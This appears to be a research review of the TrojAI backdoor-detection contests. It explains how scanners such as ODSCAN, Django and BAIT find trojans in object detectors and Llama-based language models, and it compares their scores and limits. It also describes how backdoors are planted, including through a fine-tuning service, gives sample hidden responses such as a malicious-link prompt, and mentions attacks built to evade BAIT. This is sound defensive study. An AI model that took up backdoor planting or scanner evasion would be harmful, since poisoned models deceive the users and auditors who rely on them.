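An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels every box, whereas an image classifier gives one label for the whole picture. The detector starts with many more boxes than it reports. SSD, one of the detectors in the contest, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for each picture, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. It then discards those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better box, which leaves about eight.

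Object detection gives an attacker more options. In round 10, a trigger could make the detector mislabel an object or miss it. Round 13 added triggers that are detected as objects and triggers that shift an object's bounding box to one side.

A scanner has to consider where the trigger goes, which box it affects and what the label becomes. A 300-by-300-pixel image contains about two billion possible boxes. In *ODSCAN* (2024), Cheng, Shen and colleagues adapted several image scanners to the task and found that three of them, Neural Cleanse, Tabor and Pixel, took about 50 hours per model on average. The limit in round 10 was ten minutes. Pixel is the search method from Tao's 2022 paper on trigger inversion, so one of the group's own methods was now too slow. Reese and colleagues also count ABS among the 50-hour scanners, but it took about eight minutes according to the timings in the ODSCAN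 paper.

ODSCAN simplifies the problem by treating "background" as one more class. When an object disappears, its label has changed to background. When a box shifts, one box has changed to background and a hidden box next to it has become visible. All four kinds of backdoor are therefore wrong labels on some of the 8,732 candidate boxes, which the scanner can work with before the detector discards most of them.

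The scan has three phases. In the first, ODSCAN puts random patches on or near objects of each class and records which other labels gain most. It then keeps the five most promising pairs of victim and target classes. This works because poisoning leaves a weak link between the two classes, which K-Arm's screening step also relies on.

In the second phase, ODSCAN searches for a trigger for each pair. It places the trigger only near the victim object, because triggers far away from an object rarely affect it. The search starts by pushing all relevant boxes towards the target label. Most of these boxes will never change label, and their combined loss outweighs that of the few the attacker poisoned. After this warm-up, ODSCAN therefore multiplies each box's loss by its current confidence in the target label, so a box at 0.3 counts 30 times as much as one at 0.01. On one round 13 model, the loss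 fell slowly during 20 passes of warm-up and then dropped sharply once the weighting began.

ODSCAN also searches for the trigger's shape, because many of the detectors in round 13 reacted only to a precise trigger. In model 77, the trigger was a grey triangle, and Neural Cleanse failed to find a working trigger even when Cheng and colleagues gave it the position, size and target class. ODSCAN starts with a small square and cuts off its corners with four straight lines, each described by two numbers. By adjusting these eight numbers, the search can produce triangles, rectangles and many other polygons. A sharp edge, with each pixel either inside or outside the polygon, would stop the gradient, so ODSCAN uses a steep but smooth edge instead. On model 77, it recovered a trigger close to the original that worked on every test picture.

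The third phase deals with natural triggers, which often work on more than half of the pictures in clean detectors. ODSCAN reports a backdoor only if the trigger succeeds on at least 60% of pictures and the detector's confidence in the wrong label is at least 0.8. In a small comparison, the average confidence was above 0.95 for five planted triggers and 0.8 for five natural ones. The natural triggers' average was at the threshold, so the test relies on both conditions.

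### What ODSCAN and Django achieved

Cheng and colleagues report evaluating 594 models, with an average accuracy of 0.94 for ODSCAN and 0.61 for the adapted trigger-inversion scanners. The accuracy comes from detailed results that cover only 265 models from the two TrojAI rounds, of which ODSCAN classified 251 correctly. The four adapted scanners had accuracies between 56 and 62%, even with the best threshold chosen for each. ODSCAN averaged about seven minutes per model.

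*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at why the ordinary search fails. In one poisoned detector, 84 candidate boxes surrounded the victim object, but the real trigger affected only about ten of them. Averaging the loss over all 84 hides what happens to those ten. Django weights the boxes along a bell curve, so that boxes starting to shift towards the target label count most, while those the trigger doesn't affect or whose label has already changed count little. The curve's centre and width adjust as the search proceeds. In ODSCAN, a box gains weight as its confidence rises, even after its label has changed. On 168 models with two types of backdoor, Django improved on six other scanners by up to 0.38 in ROC-AUC.

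*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) points out that both scanners need full access to the network's internals. TrojAI provided that access, but a customer who can only send pictures to an online service doesn't have it.

ODSCAN has also done badly on attacks from outside the contest. Its paper tested it on one of the four BadDet attacks, reported at least 95% accuracy, and argued that the other three resembled TrojAI's own backdoors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested those three attacks, along with some newer detectors, on 360 models. ODSCAN had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.87 for the paper's new scanner. On a further group of "scene-level" attacks, ODSCAN was right exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

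### The scores against the rivals

Reese and colleagues list the best results of the teams that used trigger inversion. The table gives the ROC-AUC first, with the cross-entropy in brackets. The target was still a cross-entropy below 0.3465.

| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (March 2021) | Sentiment | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| 6 (April 2021) | Sentiment | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
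| 7 (May 2021) | Names | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| 8 (September 2021) | Questions | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| 9 (January 2022) | Text summary round | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| 10 (August 2022) | Object detection | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| 13 (February 2023) | Object detection | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |

Purdue met the target in each of these rounds. Indiana scored slightly higher in round 5, but with about 470 test models the standard error of a score is about 0.01, so the two teams were effectively tied.

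The table overstates Purdue's lead in the text rounds because it omits teams that used other methods. According to Liu and colleagues, the strongest rivals trained a classifier on the public example models and their labels. The best of these rivals had ROC-AUCs of 0.958, 0.919 and 0.908 in rounds 5, 6 and 7, while PICCOLO scored 0.936, 0.943 and 0.920. PICCOLO took first place in rounds 6 and 7, which the organisers ranked by cross-entropy, and was the only entry to meet the target in all three rounds.

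Round 5 suited the trained classifiers because many triggers in the public models also appeared in the withheld ones. A classifier could learn to recognise those triggers, but this would not help against an attacker who chose a new one. Purdue also took advantage of the overlap by adding a trained classifier to its scanner, PICCOLO, for its round 5 entry. The entry's leaderboard score was better than PICCOLO's results without the classifier.

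Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about round 10, where ODSCAN came second with 0.951 to the winner's 0.963. All the models in that round were trained on the same image dataset, and there were only two architectures and two types of backdoor. When models are this similar, a classifier trained on example models can learn what a backdoored one typically looks like. Round 13 had four image datasets, three architectures and four types of backdoor. ODSCAN won that round with 0.926, ahead of a rival at 0.763, and was the only entry to meet the target.

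The paper presents the fall from 0.963 to 0.763 as evidence that trained classifiers could not handle the more varied round, on the assumption that another team had won round 10. But Reese and colleagues identify the winner as the Purdue group's customised version of ODSCAN, and their scores for Purdue match the winning scores. The group therefore held the top two places, and the 0.963 and 0.763 come from different teams.

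Other results in the paper support the explanation better. Cheng and colleagues trained MNTD, a published classifier of this kind, on some of the contest models and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.73 and 0.91 on the two architectures whose models were all trained on the same pictures. On artificial traffic signs, where each model was trained on a different set of signs, it scored between 0.58 and 0.66. ODSCAN scored at least 0.93 on the shared pictures and at least 0.84 on the signs.

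## The large language model round and the program's verdict, 2024 to 2026

Round 19 (April 2024) was the first TrojAI round on large language models, which write free text instead of choosing from a list of labels. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the round's documentation, describes the networks as versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Scanners had 30 minutes for each network. The backdoors made a model reply to a certain word or phrase with a certain text. The documentation lists two public training models, both with backdoors, but the dataset table of Reese and colleagues lists 12. Either number is very small for training a classifier on example models, which had rivalled Purdue's approach in the early text rounds.

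Shen, Cheng and colleagues presented Purdue's scanner for this round, BAIT, at a leading security conference (*BAIT*, 2025). Shen and Cheng share lead authorship. Tao is fourth of the 11 authors and is listed under the University of Utah, but the affiliation doesn't show whether Tao worked on BAIT before or after moving there. Tao also teaches the method at Utah, in a lecture called *Large Language Model Security*.

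### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger that leads to a particular label. A sentiment classifier has only two labels, so the scanner can try both, but a backdoored language model's hidden response can be any text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token responses. Shen and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the response together, using four existing search methods, including their own DBS. On one backdoored model, the loss was still about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and response.

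BAIT ignores the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the prompt and the tokens before it. If an attacker trains it to answer a trigger with "Click <malicious_url> for more information", the training links the trigger to this sentence. It also links "Click" to the words that follow, even when the trigger is absent.

A scanner can test for it by asking the model something ordinary, such as the names of two national parks, and starting its reply with "Click". A clean model continues with something about parks, or something else if the question is about cooking, but the backdoored model completes the attacker's sentence either way.

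Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. If the scanner supplies the first t − 1 tokens of the hidden response, the average probability that the model writes the next one correctly is at least about

ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that contain the trigger, and α is the probability that the model gives the whole response when the trigger is present. β is the corresponding probability for ordinary training responses, *m* is the length of the hidden response in tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

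The bound follows from Bayes' rule. In training, the opening words of the response occurred almost only after the trigger, so supplying them has nearly the same effect as supplying the trigger. The second term in the denominator accounts for the same words occurring in an ordinary response, and it is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size.

For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned examples, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a ten-token response, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one, so a scanner given the first token can recover the rest of the response by always taking the most likely next token.

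The derivation assumes that the trigger and the response never occur in the clean training data. But many responses start with common words, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the measured probabilities can fall below the bound.

### How BAIT scans a model

The first token is unknown, so the scanner tries every token in the vocabulary. It places each one at the start of the reply to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts. It then adds a token to the reply and repeats the step until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens. A reply's score is the average probability of its tokens after the first. BAIT reports a backdoor if the best reply scores above 0.9.

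With only twenty prompts, the search can pick the wrong token because it always takes the most likely one. One test model had the hidden response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search chose "are", produced a sentence about looking for a web developer that scored 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 or more prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

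BAIT deals with this by looking one step ahead. When several tokens have similar probabilities, it tries the five most likely and checks how probable the model's top next token is after each. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so the scanner picked "have". When one token is clearly the most likely, BAIT skips the check, and when the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it abandons that reply.

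In a trial on two groups of ten models, the version without lookahead had ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took almost an hour per model. Looking ahead only when necessary gave the same result in 9 to 12 minutes.

### Results on the group's own models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, most of which they had trained themselves. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.98 across eight groups containing 122 of these models. Five rival methods averaged 0.61, and the best, DBS, reached 0.64. None of the rivals was built to search for an unknown response, so the comparison mainly shows that the older approach doesn't carry over to language models.

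At the threshold of 0.9, the published precision and recall figures correspond to two mistakes in 122 models, one missed backdoor and one false alarm. On four newer kinds of attack, the backdoored models exceeded the threshold by a smaller margin, scoring between 0.91 and 0.94, while their clean counterparts scored between 0.23 and 0.57. These tests used only one backdoored and one clean model per attack.

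BAIT also correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. The test included only five models for each of four base models, three with backdoors and two without, and each scan took between 53 and 95 minutes. Scan time also depends on vocabulary size, because the scanner has to try every token as a first word. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40 minutes on average, which would have been too slow for round 19. The Llama 2 models from that round took about six minutes.

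BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, which some online services supply, while the group's object-detection scanners need the network's parameters. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT scored all three at 0.99 or higher. It recovered the exact response from two, even though the service gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

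### The perfect score in round 19

BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in round 19, and Reese and colleagues credit it with first place in both revisions of the round. The group developed the scanner during the first revision, and it scored 1.00 on its first attempt at the second, without tuning. This is stronger evidence than the score alone because it rules out gradual fitting to the test set through repeated submissions. No other team submitted anything for the second revision until weeks later.

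First place means less than usual here, because four teams had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 by July 2024. SRI was one of them, and its cross-entropy of 0.28 was better than Purdue's 0.32. Their positions had been reversed in round 4. A scanner that always gave the correct answer a probability of 73% would have a cross-entropy of 0.32, so Purdue's probabilities were rather cautious, even though its scanner ranked the models perfectly.

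The test set held 12 models, and NIST states that half the models in the round had backdoors, which makes six. A random ranking of the 12 would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so BAIT clearly detects backdoors of this kind, but its reliability is much less certain. A scanner that misses 39% of such backdoors would still find all six about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. The same limit applies to the false alarm rate, since only six models were clean.

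The backdoors were also easy to find. Reese and colleagues attribute this to the fixed trigger and response phrases, which appeared many times in the training that planted the backdoor and rarely elsewhere. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given "mercury" would always add the other two words. BAIT exploits this tendency to complete memorised phrases. Every backdoor in the round also had to work on more than 95% of triggered inputs, which favours strong memorisation.

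The organisers changed the design for the next detection round on language models, in October 2024. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) describes the round's networks as language models trained to follow instructions. The triggers were still fixed words or phrases, but the responses now varied. In one example from Reese and colleagues, the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a made-up product related to it. The models wrote advertisements that weren't in their training data. BAIT looks for a single response that follows from its first word whatever the prompt, and a backdoor with varying responses may not have one.

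This round would have tested BAIT much more severely, with 136 models in the test set, but the final report's table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for the round from Purdue or anyone else. Reese and colleagues write that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but they appear to mean the two revisions of round 19, the only language model results they give for BAIT.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

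A backdoor that works on one input in five may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly or reach many users, and it takes fewer poisoned examples than a more reliable one. The program's evaluators tested whether scanners could find such backdoors, using models that NIST had trained but excluded from the contest because their triggers were too unreliable.

The first test used models that had been excluded from the question-answering round of August 2023. Most of them scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for producing the attacker's answer, whereas the contest required at least 0.75. The evaluators ran every submission made up to March 2024 on these models. The median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so the scanners' performance hardly depended on the backdoor's strength.

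Results on large language models were much worse. The evaluators ran each team's best submission on 12 excluded models from round 19. The four scanners with perfect scores in the contest now varied widely, and the worst fell from 1.00 to about 0.5, which is close to guessing. Individual scores are imprecise with so few models, but that drop is too large to dismiss. Reese and colleagues don't name the four scanners, so none of these results can be attributed to Purdue.

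The theory behind BAIT suggests that the scanner may have trouble with weak backdoors. If α falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the example above, the bound for the tenth token drops from 0.78 to 0.17, and the correct token is no longer guaranteed to be the most likely one. This is only a lower bound, so the scanner may do better in practice.

### Purdue's record across the program

The final report's table of trigger inversion results covers 17 rounds and three teams. The last column of the summary below shows the number of rounds in which a team's cross-entropy was below 0.3465, the target from the early rounds.

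| Team | Rounds listed | ROC-AUC | Rounds within target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 12 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 12 |
| SRI | 10 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 5 |
| Indiana | 8 | 0.61 to 0.95 | 1 |

Purdue was the most consistent team in the table. The five rounds without Purdue were an image round in September 2022, two on reinforcement learning (software agents that learn by trial and error) and two on cybersecurity. SRI is the only team listed for these, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 or higher in three but only 0.71 on a network-traffic task. The table doesn't show whether Purdue stayed out of these rounds or entered and did badly.

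The table's selection of rounds probably makes trigger inversion as a whole look more successful than it was. The program built datasets for 25 detection rounds, but the table omits eight, including the question-answering round of August 2023 and the language model round of October 2024. It also leaves out teams that relied on other methods, so Purdue's 12 entries cannot all be counted as wins.

### The program's verdict

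Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially once the models became larger. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a network's parameters. It is much faster and works well on small models when the team has examples to compare them with, but the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex networks.

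They count BAIT as trigger inversion, although it never reconstructs a trigger. Purdue's success in round 19 is therefore poor evidence that searching for triggers works on large language models. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, methods that did search for triggers were barely better than chance.

According to the report, trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and can fail when several triggers lead to the same target or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. The K-Arm results on large triggers and the ODSCAN results on attacks from outside the contest are consistent with these limits.

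Although scanners of all kinds coped well with changes of architecture and source dataset, they were extremely sensitive to how the model had been trained, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A buyer seldom knows these training settings, and an attacker can choose them freely. The model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger also affected the scanners' performance. Reese and colleagues conclude that teams had devoted much of their effort to tuning scanners for the round at hand.

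In an experiment on 40 models trained for round 19, the way a backdoor was planted affected how well it could be detected. The evaluators trained simple classifiers to recognise an active backdoor from a model's internal signals. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. These classifiers needed examples of the trigger in use, so they could not have served as scanners in the contest.

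False alarms remained a problem until the end. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which can behave much like planted backdoors. False alarms sometimes depended on how much adversarial training the clean models had received. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the gains from combining did not always carry over to the holdout models.

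Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they describe as a security crisis. They argue that the huge number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. The program tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, but not advanced reasoning models or agents that act on a user's behalf.

### Scanning language models after TrojAI

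Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the number of possible inputs is less of an obstacle than the report implies. BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the input that triggers it, so even an abstract trigger should make no difference as long as the response is fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, at universities in Chengdu and Hong Kong, also found independently that a backdoored model produces the attacker's response with abnormally high and consistent confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock."

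Other researchers have made searching for triggers more practical. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It first gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples, which often contain the complete trigger, then looks for candidate triggers only in those texts.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reports recovering the real trigger phrases, but the method needs a few clean prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen. That is feasible for a model that answers "positive" or "negative" but much harder for one that writes free text. The method also has to exclude words such as "magnificent", which naturally push an answer towards "positive". Such words are the text equivalent of the natural triggers that caused the false alarms in round 2.

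BAIT relies on a fixed response, which could be a weakness with models that write code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT as looking for sequences that stay the same whatever the prompt. Code has to fit the program around it, so an attacker's addition may vary from one prompt to the next.

The report's other reason for pessimism, the subtlety of newer attacks, has held up better. Attackers can design backdoors to escape BAIT, but in the group's own tests, doing so made the models noticeably less useful. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a newer kind of backdoor that BAIT missed entirely, although BAIT raised no false alarms on the clean models.
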